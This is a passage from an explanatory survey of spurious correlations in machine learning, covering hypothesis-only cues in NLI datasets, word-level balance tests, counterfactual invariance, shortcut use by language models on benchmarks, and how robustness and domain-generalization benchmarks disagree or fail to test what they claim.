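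The classifier's success shows that the cues exist, but a model that reads both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the first set of SNLI examples and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model used the cues, although the second set could also be harder for other reasons, as some of the CounterAnimal photographs were. The model must also have used other information, presumably from the premise, because the hypothesis-only classifier's cues gave the wrong answer for every example in the second set.

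How well the hypothesis alone predicts the label depends on the dataset. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. The problem remains when a language model writes the examples instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

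*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, seems to have fewer such cues. Two language models had F1 scores of 77–88% with both sentences and 21–29% with the hypothesis alone. (F1 combines the share of a label's examples that a model finds with the share of its guesses of that label that are right.) The paper notes that 21–29% is below the random baseline of 33.3%. But a model that always answered "neutral" would have an average F1 of only about 17% over three equally common labels, so a low score does not prove that the cues are absent.

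### A test for suspicious words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose in *Competency Problems* that, in tasks meant to require full understanding of language, no single word should make any label more likely than the others. In a sentiment task, for instance, "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative texts, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

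Whether the rule applies depends on the purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept "amazing" as a useful feature when the aim is only to sort film reviews accurately, but object to it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

To find words that break the rule, they calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those examples with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information. Suppose a word appears in 400 NLI examples and half of them are contradictions, compared with an expected third. Then

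$$z = \frac{0.500 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 400}} \approx 7.1.$$

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so some will look unbalanced by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 1% by the number of words, which puts the cutoff at a $z$ of about 5. The word in the example is well above it. If the word had appeared in only 40 examples, the same share of contradictions would give a $z$ of 2.2, below the cutoff. A word in 100,000 examples would exceed the cutoff if just 34.1% of them were contradictions. The test measures how certain it is that a word is unbalanced, so a very common word can exceed the cutoff while being almost useless for prediction.

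More data does not solve the problem. Gardner and colleagues imagine a dataset with two labels whose writers start from balanced examples, but discard an example with probability $r$ whenever a certain word appears with the first label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the second label is $1/(2-r)$. If $r$ is 0.5, this share is two thirds regardless of the dataset's size, and a larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

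Many words in SNLI fail the test, including common words such as "for" and "to", which correlate with the neutral label. To check whether a model had learned these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI, inputs containing a single word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the correlations, but it had nothing else to use in a one-word input, and the researchers concede that it may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

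### Uninformative words and invariant predictions

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this rule treats very different correlations alike. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" might both predict a positive review in some dataset, but a reviewer could easily dislike pizza and would hardly use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

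Gardner and colleagues want words to be uninformative, meaning that no word alone predicts the label. Invariance is the separate requirement that a model's prediction stay the same when someone changes a word that doesn't affect the true label. Eisenstein uses an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property guarantees the other.

If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative, the name of the dish is informative. Yet changing the dish in a review would not change whether the writer enjoyed it. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a dataset contains these four sentences equally often:

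| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great | positive |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't great | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |

Every word appears equally often with each label, so the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But swapping "was" and "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, so a model would be useless if its predictions stayed the same after the swap.

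This balance fails if reviewers negate less than half the time, or negate more in bad reviews than in good ones, because at least one of the words then becomes informative. A richer grammar adds more conditions of this kind, so almost no natural collection of text could meet them all. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations to worry about are those in which a word predicts the label even though changing the word would not change the label. Counting words is enough to find which ones predict the label, but determining whether changing a word would change the label requires knowledge of the task.

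The two positions are partly about different questions. Gardner and colleagues mainly ask what a test of understanding should contain, while Eisenstein asks which correlations will fail on new data. In Bell and Wang's terms, the first question is mostly about relevance and the second about generalisability. Under either view, the $z$ test is a good way to list words that may be spurious, but many of those words will be harmless or useful to someone building a product.

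Eisenstein also admits that neither demand explains why many researchers intuitively find it worse for a model to associate "not" with a label than to associate "great" with one. Both words can change the sentiment, and a dataset can be balanced for either.

### The limits of balancing

A dataset that passes the single-word test can still contain other cues. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set with two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears once with each label. A model can get all four right by memorising the pairs, but it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

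Pairs of words could also be balanced by adding a copy of each phrase with an extra marker and the opposite label. No pair would then predict the label, but the combination of all three items would. Balancing triples would remove that too. If the balancing continues up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the text predicts the label, and a model cannot learn the task from the dataset.

Deleting or editing examples does not always remove a dataset's cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral examples, which creates a new cue. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that small edits to a biased dataset can balance it if they change the label about half the time. They then examined two sets of human edits. For the typical word in a set of yes/no questions, 43% of the edits changed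 the answer, and few words in the edited questions failed the test. Every edit to a set of film reviews reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals. This is expected, because a word that the editor leaves unchanged switches from predicting one label to predicting the other.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable, because a reader needs default assumptions whenever a text leaves something out. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, but a model could not learn this from a dataset in which half the recipients were unhappy. However, Schwartz and Stanovsky think models should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

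They recommend teaching models more about negation, sarcasm and other contexts, and allowing them to decline to answer. For example, they gave a sentiment model a sentence saying that a film had, to the writer's "great surprise", turned out differently than expected. The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence.

### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

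Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide spurious words by their effect on the true label. They use two probabilities from the study of causation. Let $x$ mean that a word is present and $x'$ that it is absent or replaced. Let $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ be the labels that the same text would have in each case. Then

$$\text{necessity} = P(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid x,\, Y = y), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(Y_{x} = y \mid x',\, Y \neq y).$$

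Necessity is the chance that an example with the word would lose its label if someone replaced the word. Sufficiency is the chance that an example without the word would gain the label if someone added the word.

A film director's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film, so a sentiment model should ignore the name. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient in one example from their paper, where the premise states that a difference compounds to a large sum over time and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts it. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't create one.

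Joshi and colleagues call a word spurious to the extent that it is insufficient. Under this definition "not" is spurious even though a perfect reader depends on it, and they acknowledge that almost any feature in language would be. In practice, though, a model should ignore the director's name but use "not" together with the words around it.

They tested what happens when a model loses access to each kind of feature. For the necessary feature, they used word overlap instead of "not". Word overlap is the share of a hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence would usually break the entailment. Overlap alone is not enough, since the same premise contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. For the irrelevant feature, they added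 "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses, 90% of which were neutral.

They trained the language model RoBERTa on data in which the feature and the label were independent, then repeatedly found and removed directions in the model's internal representation that revealed the feature. Once overlap had become hard to detect, accuracy fell sharply on the examples where overlap was misleading. Doing the same for exclamation marks made little difference. They attribute the drop to the way language combines features, because a representation of what overlap means in a particular sentence also contains the overlap itself. The same reasoning applies to "not", since a model that cannot detect the word cannot work out what it negates.

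The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also complicates tests of whether a model relies on a feature. If a word is irrelevant, a tester can change it and see whether the prediction changes. If the word is necessary, the prediction should change, so the tester has to keep the word and vary the rest of the sentence, which can introduce new difficulties. For example, RoBERTa scored 93.6% on MultiNLI examples with high word overlap but no entailment, and 56.2% on the same kind of example in HANS, a set written to expose reliance on overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

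### Whether the text causes the label

When a model should ignore a feature, the right statistical check for whether it does depends on how the labels arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model counterfactually invariant to a property $Z$ if its prediction $f(X)$ for a text $X$ would stay the same had $Z$ been different. Nobody can observe the text a reviewer would have written about a different film, so the researchers look for conditions that every invariant model must satisfy in ordinary data.

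Consider a website of film reviews, where $Z$ is the film's genre and a model should ignore it. The label $Y$ could be either of two ratings:

- The reviewer's star rating of the film. The reviewer's opinion comes first and the text explains it, so the label causes the text. An invariant model must satisfy $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Among reviews with the same star rating, its predictions must have the same distribution for every genre.
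- The readers' rating of how helpful the review is. Readers rate the text after reading it, so the text causes the label. If genre and rating are correlated only because of a common cause, an invariant model must satisfy $f(X) \perp Z$. Its predictions must have the same distribution for every genre overall.

Using the wrong condition can make a model less accurate. Suppose the site has equal numbers of comedy and horror reviews, and reviewers recommend 80% of the comedies but only 40% of the horror films. A model that recognised every opinion correctly and ignored genre would label 80% of the comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews positive, which satisfies the first condition. To satisfy the second, it would have to label the same share of each genre positive, and it would then be wrong about at least 20% of all reviews.

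The opposite error is possible with helpfulness. Suppose reviews of comedies and horror films are equally well written, but readers of the horror reviews rate them more strictly. A model that scores reviews only on their writing will give both genres the same distribution of scores, as it should. But among the reviews rated helpful, the horror reviews will be better written on average, because they had to satisfy stricter readers. The model will therefore score them higher, and the first condition would penalise it for this difference.

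The direction of cause does not always determine which condition applies. If genre and helpfulness are correlated because of how someone selected the reviews, and the correlation is otherwise purely spurious, the first condition applies again. The direction can also be debatable, as it was for handwritten digits.

Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. The label was the review's helpfulness in one task and, in the other, whether the product was in the category "Clothing", which influences what people write. In both tasks, the model was supposed to ignore the review's sentiment. The matching penalty made its predictions change less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. In the clothing task, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than it was with no penalty.

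They also applied the method to negation in MultiNLI. The crowd workers knew which label they had to produce before they wrote the hypothesis, so the label caused the text. As predicted, the first condition greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the second did not help. Each group combined a label with the presence or absence of a negation word.

The statistical condition is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' argument that a model needs negation words. It only requires a model's predictions for contradictions to have the same distribution with and without a negation word, and likewise for the other labels. A model that always interprets "not" correctly satisfies it. Full invariance is a stronger condition that would require the same prediction after someone deleted "not", even though the deletion often changes the correct label.

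### Word patterns in language-model benchmarks

People usually test large language models without training them on the benchmark first, so a model has less opportunity to learn the habits of a particular group of crowd workers. The cues may still be present. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with simple classifiers that used only single words, pairs of words or measures of readability. They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa,

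$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. With two equally common answers, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the benchmarks and above 0.6 on some of them, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning. These classifiers cannot reason about law or space, so the answers must be partly predictable from the wording.

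Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether language models use these patterns by comparing the models' accuracy on questions the classifiers got right with their accuracy on questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first set, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for multiple tests. The evidence was weaker or absent for the other seven model families. The researchers call these findings inconclusive, partly because the questions in the first set may be easier.

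Tests on more recent models give stronger evidence that they can use such cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from NLI examples and measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survived:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and had an $R$ of 72, so it was still right about 73% of the time without nouns.

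ANLI has fewer cues than MultiNLI because its writers tried to fool strong models. The seven language models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, although this result comes from only 400 examples per task.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether the models might have memorised MultiNLI examples by searching a public collection of training text related to the data behind two of the models. The collection contained the premises of 21% of MultiNLI examples and of more than 70% of examples in the first two parts of ANLI. Models were no more robust on examples whose premises appeared there, so familiarity does not seem to explain why MultiNLI was easier without nouns.

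They then built new examples from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. When the researchers instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the difference reversed.

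This is good evidence that current models can use the cues, even without training on the dataset, but weaker evidence that they rely on them in ordinary sentences. A person labelling a pair of sentences with the nouns removed would also do well to guess "contradiction" on seeing "not". As with the tests of texture and shape, removing information measures something different from putting two cues in conflict. With the sentences intact, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MultiNLI and 75.2% on ANLI, so it can do much of the task even where the cues are scarce.

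### Answering without the question

A related test hides the question and shows a model only the possible answers. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models this test on three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often did something more sophisticated than the hypothesis-only classifier, though their behaviour looks similar. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question had been. When a model guessed the question and chose the right answer on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it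 chose the wrong answer. Written reasoning does not always reliably show how a model reached its answer, but these texts passed three checks, including one in which they revealed cues that the researchers had planted.

Inferring a question from its answers requires knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test, so success without the question does not always indicate a spurious feature. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, gives further reason to distinguish success without the question from the use of shortcuts. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on questions the toolkit flagged for shortcuts than on the rest.

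A small edit may remove a shallow cue. One science question was which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

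## Robustness benchmarks that disagree

A developer whose model relies on a spurious feature can choose from more than 20 mitigation methods, which are training or retraining procedures meant to reduce that reliance. To help with the choice, each benchmark ranks the methods by a score, usually worst-group accuracy, on a particular dataset. But a method that does well on one benchmark can do badly on another, as one would expect if the harm a feature does depends on the data and the model.

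Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark collection SubpopBench in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift and not with others. Bell and colleagues then checked whether the published scores on different datasets agreed. The method rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly similar. Methods that ranked high on Waterbirds tended to rank low on NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water and dim light. DFR, the last-layer retraining method that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

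Neither benchmark was so easy that nearly every method got a perfect score, which can make rankings meaningless. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations across methods of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Some of the disagreement may be noise. In Bell and colleagues' own results, the best method on Waterbirds was LISA, which trains on blends of examples, rather than DFR.

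### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

- Standard training does much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracy across groups.
- Different methods get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
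- The benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks about which methods are best, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

The first two requirements tend to go together, because methods can differ only slightly when standard training already performs about equally well on every group. Checking the third requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called $K$, which measures how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task.

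To calculate $K$, they train the same network twice on the benchmark. One copy gets standard training. For the other, they multiply the error on each training example by

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the number in the same group as example $i$. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86, so that small group counts as much in total as any other. A network that used only the background would now do badly in training. Then

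$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{standard}})},$$

where $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and true labels of the worst group in the test set. The numerator is the probability that the reweighted model gives to those labels, and the denominator is the probability that the standard model gives to them.

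Suppose that, for a typical image in the worst group, the standard model gives the true label a probability of 0.3 and the reweighted model gives it 0.8. That image contributes $\ln(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. An image contributes zero if both models give its true label the same probability. A negative $K$ means reweighting made the model worse on the group it should have helped.

### Why mutual information cannot replace K

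Researchers often measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the spurious attribute $A$:

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Both depend only on how often each combination of label and attribute occurs. In a set of bird pictures with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background matches the bird 95% of the time, the mutual information between background and label is about 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. Replacing every background with random noise, while keeping the record of which pictures used to show water, would leave the mutual information at 0.71 bits, even though no model could then use the background. Covering the birds with noise instead would push a model towards using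 the background, but the mutual information would again stay the same.

Bell and colleagues made changes like these to Waterbirds and recalculated $K$. Adding noise to the background or replacing it with plain grey lowered $K$, while adding noise over the birds raised it. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA also raised $K$. In a version of Waterbirds with no correlation, adding noise to the background did not lower $K$.

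They also built two datasets to check the statistic. Citybirds replaces the water and land scenes in Waterbirds with urban and rural ones, and it had the same $K$. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the spurious attribute. A simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, so the correlation should do little harm, and $K$ was only 0.22.

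### Which benchmarks fail

The table gives $K$, the spread of a standard model's accuracy across groups in percentage points, and the method with the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Spurious attribute | K | Spread across groups | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | DFR |
| CheXpert | race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | CBLoss |
| Waterbirds | water or land | 1.32 | 12.65 | LISA |
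| Citybirds | urban or rural scene | 1.32 | 15.57 | ReWeight |
| CivilComments (online comments) | group targeted | 1.00 | 19.40 | GroupDRO |
| Coloured MNIST | colour | 0.80 | 35.68 | LISA |
| Animals vs. Plants | continent | 0.22 | 6.47 | GroupDRO |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | ReSample |
| ImageNetBG | background | −0.01 | 0.65 | CRT |
| MultiNLI | negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | GroupDRO |
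| NICO++ | six settings | −0.47 | 11.14 | Focal |

Eight methods each come first on at least one of the eleven benchmarks. Some are very simple, such as ReWeight, which is the weighting used to calculate $K$, and ReSample, which shows the model examples from small groups more often.

ImageNetBG, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, fails all three requirements. A standard model does about equally well on all its groups, and the methods' scores have a standard deviation of only 2.16 points. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third requirement. Bell and colleagues tested that requirement by measuring how steeply each benchmark's agreement with the others fell as the difference in $K$ grew. The slope was 0.41 for Waterbirds and 0.34 for CelebA, but 0.03 for ImageNetBG, −0.01 for Animals vs. Plants and −0.04 for MultiNLI.

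SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so the methods use the class labels instead. Reweighting the classes does nothing to separate an object from its background, so we would expect a $K$ of −0.01 even if the network relied heavily on backgrounds. The result is a good reason not to use this version of ImageNetBG to rank methods, but it is little evidence about whether backgrounds mislead ImageNet models.

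Bell and colleagues calculated $K$ with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they warn against comparing values from different base models. This is a problem for their verdict on MultiNLI, because the only other text benchmark in the table is CivilComments, so the slope for MultiNLI must come mainly from comparisons with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues add that the verdict is not a criticism of MultiNLI as a language dataset, because its makers did not design it to test robustness to spurious correlations.

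NICO++ meets the requirements, although its $K$ of −0.47 suggests that spurious correlation is not the main difficulty. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) instead presents it as a test of how well models cope with new domains, and criticises earlier datasets for having too few domains or unrealistic shifts. A method that rebalances groups may help on Waterbirds but not on NICO++, even if neither benchmark is faulty.

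CelebA meets Bell and colleagues' requirements for a valid benchmark, but they argue that nobody should use it as one, because its binary gender labels come from annotators' perceptions and could reinforce harmful views about gender.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest two alternatives to using the method with the best average over all the benchmarks. A developer with a new dataset could average only over the valid benchmarks, or calculate $K$ for the dataset and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$.

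The test treated each dataset in turn as the new one. GroupDRO had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample had the best average over the valid ones. The test also included Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The table shows worst-group accuracies.

| New dataset | Closest valid benchmark | GroupDRO | ReSample | Best method on closest |
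|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

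Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie, because the closest benchmark also led to ReSample. Most of the gains are small. On Dollar Street, the only dataset not already in their benchmark analysis, the improvement was 0.60 points over GroupDRO and 0.44 over ReSample.

The one large difference was on MetaShift, where the recommended method scored 7.69 points lower than ReSample. Across all eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using ReSample and 71.5% for always using GroupDRO. The evidence therefore supports leaving out invalid benchmarks somewhat better than it supports matching by $K$.

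The failure on MetaShift may be due to a shortage of benchmarks. MetaShift has a $K$ of 0.18, while the closest valid benchmark, Coloured MNIST, has a $K$ of 0.80. A larger collection might contain a better match. But a close match was not enough for Citybirds, which has the same $K$ and group sizes as Waterbirds. The best method on Waterbirds scored 0.94 points lower on Citybirds than GroupDRO did.

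The scores on NICO++ also look very noisy. 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% (the best score in the first table) equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. Bell and colleagues used three training runs per method, so these scores could come from a worst group with only 15 test images. If so, the difference between GroupDRO and ReSample is one image in one run.

Developers may find it more useful that four methods (CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO) had high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks.

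### What K can miss

$K$ requires someone to label the spurious feature in every image. When Bell and colleagues flipped some of these labels at random, $K$ became worse at detecting the correlation. Even accurate labels can omit a feature that matters. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmark datasets do not fully capture the datasets' spurious correlations, and *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises the usual assumption that a dataset contains only one shortcut. If a network uses an unlabelled cue, $K$ may be close to zero even if the cue does serious harm.

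A value of $K$ also applies only to one kind of network. The image results come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In earlier experiments on Waterbirds, networks trained from scratch had much lower worst-group accuracy, so their $K$ could be quite different. A developer using another type of network would have to recalculate $K$ for every benchmark before looking for the closest benchmark.

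The statistic is also partly circular, because ReWeight is both used to compute it and one of the methods being ranked. A high $K$ means that the spurious feature does harm and that reweighting can repair some of it, so a low $K$ can mean either that the feature does no harm or that reweighting cannot repair the harm. If a training set contained no waterbirds on land, for example, the network would probably rely on the background even more, but reweighting would have no such examples to emphasise, so $K$ could be near zero.

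To check whether the choice of reweighting mattered, Bell and colleagues calculated $K$ with GroupDRO instead. The two versions correlated at 0.97 across the benchmarks and their modified copies. Changing the learning rate or the batch size also had little effect, with correlations above 0.9. But GroupDRO is another of the ranked methods, and it also needs group labels and some counterexamples in the training data, so this check cannot rule out the circularity.

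### Accuracy on the line

In the robustness benchmarks discussed so far, researchers had identified a spurious feature. In another type of benchmark, they train models on data from several sources, such as hospitals, and test them on data from a new one. If models commonly rely on spurious features, testing on a new source should reveal it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven such datasets, and compared standard training with methods designed for new domains. Carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best of the specialised methods.

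Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found an even more reassuring pattern. They trained a wide range of models on one dataset and tested each on new examples from the same distribution and on examples from a shifted one. They converted both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and plotted one against the other. The conversion spreads out accuracies that would otherwise bunch together near 0% and 100%.

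On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a similar reproduction, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on later ones. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

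Models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data, and many researchers took this as evidence that spurious features matter little in practice. A harmful spurious feature should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data. If models differed mainly in how much they used such features, the most accurate models on familiar data would be the least accurate on shifted data. Since the opposite is true, the simplest way to make a model robust seems to be to make it more accurate. Miller and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether improving accuracy on familiar data was the only or even the best way to improve accuracy under a shift.

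An upward slope shows only that models keep their ranking under the shift. If every model relied on the same spurious feature and lost 20 points, the ranking would not change. Something similar happened on CounterAnimal, where more accurate models did better on both groups of photographs but nearly all models lost accuracy on the hard group. Miller and colleagues' lines also generally lie off the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal.

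Performance on familiar data does not always predict performance on shifted data. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue slides, the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For wildlife photographs, a linear fit between performance on familiar camera traps and performance on new ones had an $R^2$ of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

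### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

One explanation for the upward lines is that most of these benchmarks never make a spurious feature misleading enough to do harm, so a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well on the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call such benchmarks misspecified because they do not test what people use them to test.

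The workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* informally describes a condition under which a distribution shift reveals reliance on spurious features. The spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Later work derives conditions of this kind.

A small example shows why weakening the correlation slightly is not enough. Let the core and the spurious feature each be a number with a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best classifier on these training data adds the two numbers. Suppose the mean of the spurious feature then changes from 1 to $m$ (and from −1 to $-m$ for the other class). The accuracy of the classifier becomes

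$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

while a classifier that uses only the core feature keeps its accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%.

| $m$ on the shifted data | Spurious feature alone | Both features | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the mean falls by half, the classifier that uses both features loses 6.5 points but still does better than the other. It falls behind only when $m$ drops below about 0.41. The model that uses the spurious feature would therefore score higher on a benchmark with a mild shift, and a developer could mistake that higher score for robustness.

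Salaudeen and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. They examined widely used datasets and found that most still show it. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these included image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that also contains Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line, and not averaging results over several datasets. They suggest looking for suitable data in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation abruptly.

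This result gives a way to rule benchmarks out, but it is less useful for ruling them in, because the line can disappear for other reasons. If training runs gave erratic results or the shifted test set were tiny, the points would scatter even if no spurious feature were involved. Someone who picks a benchmark because it lacks a clear trend still has to find out why the trend is missing.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A hospital may want to know how well a model will perform on its own patients. If the test images come from those patients, a high score is evidence that the model will perform well, even if it uses a correlation that its developers dislike. The same images would be a poor test of whether the model could perform well without that correlation.

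### An average that hides a reversal

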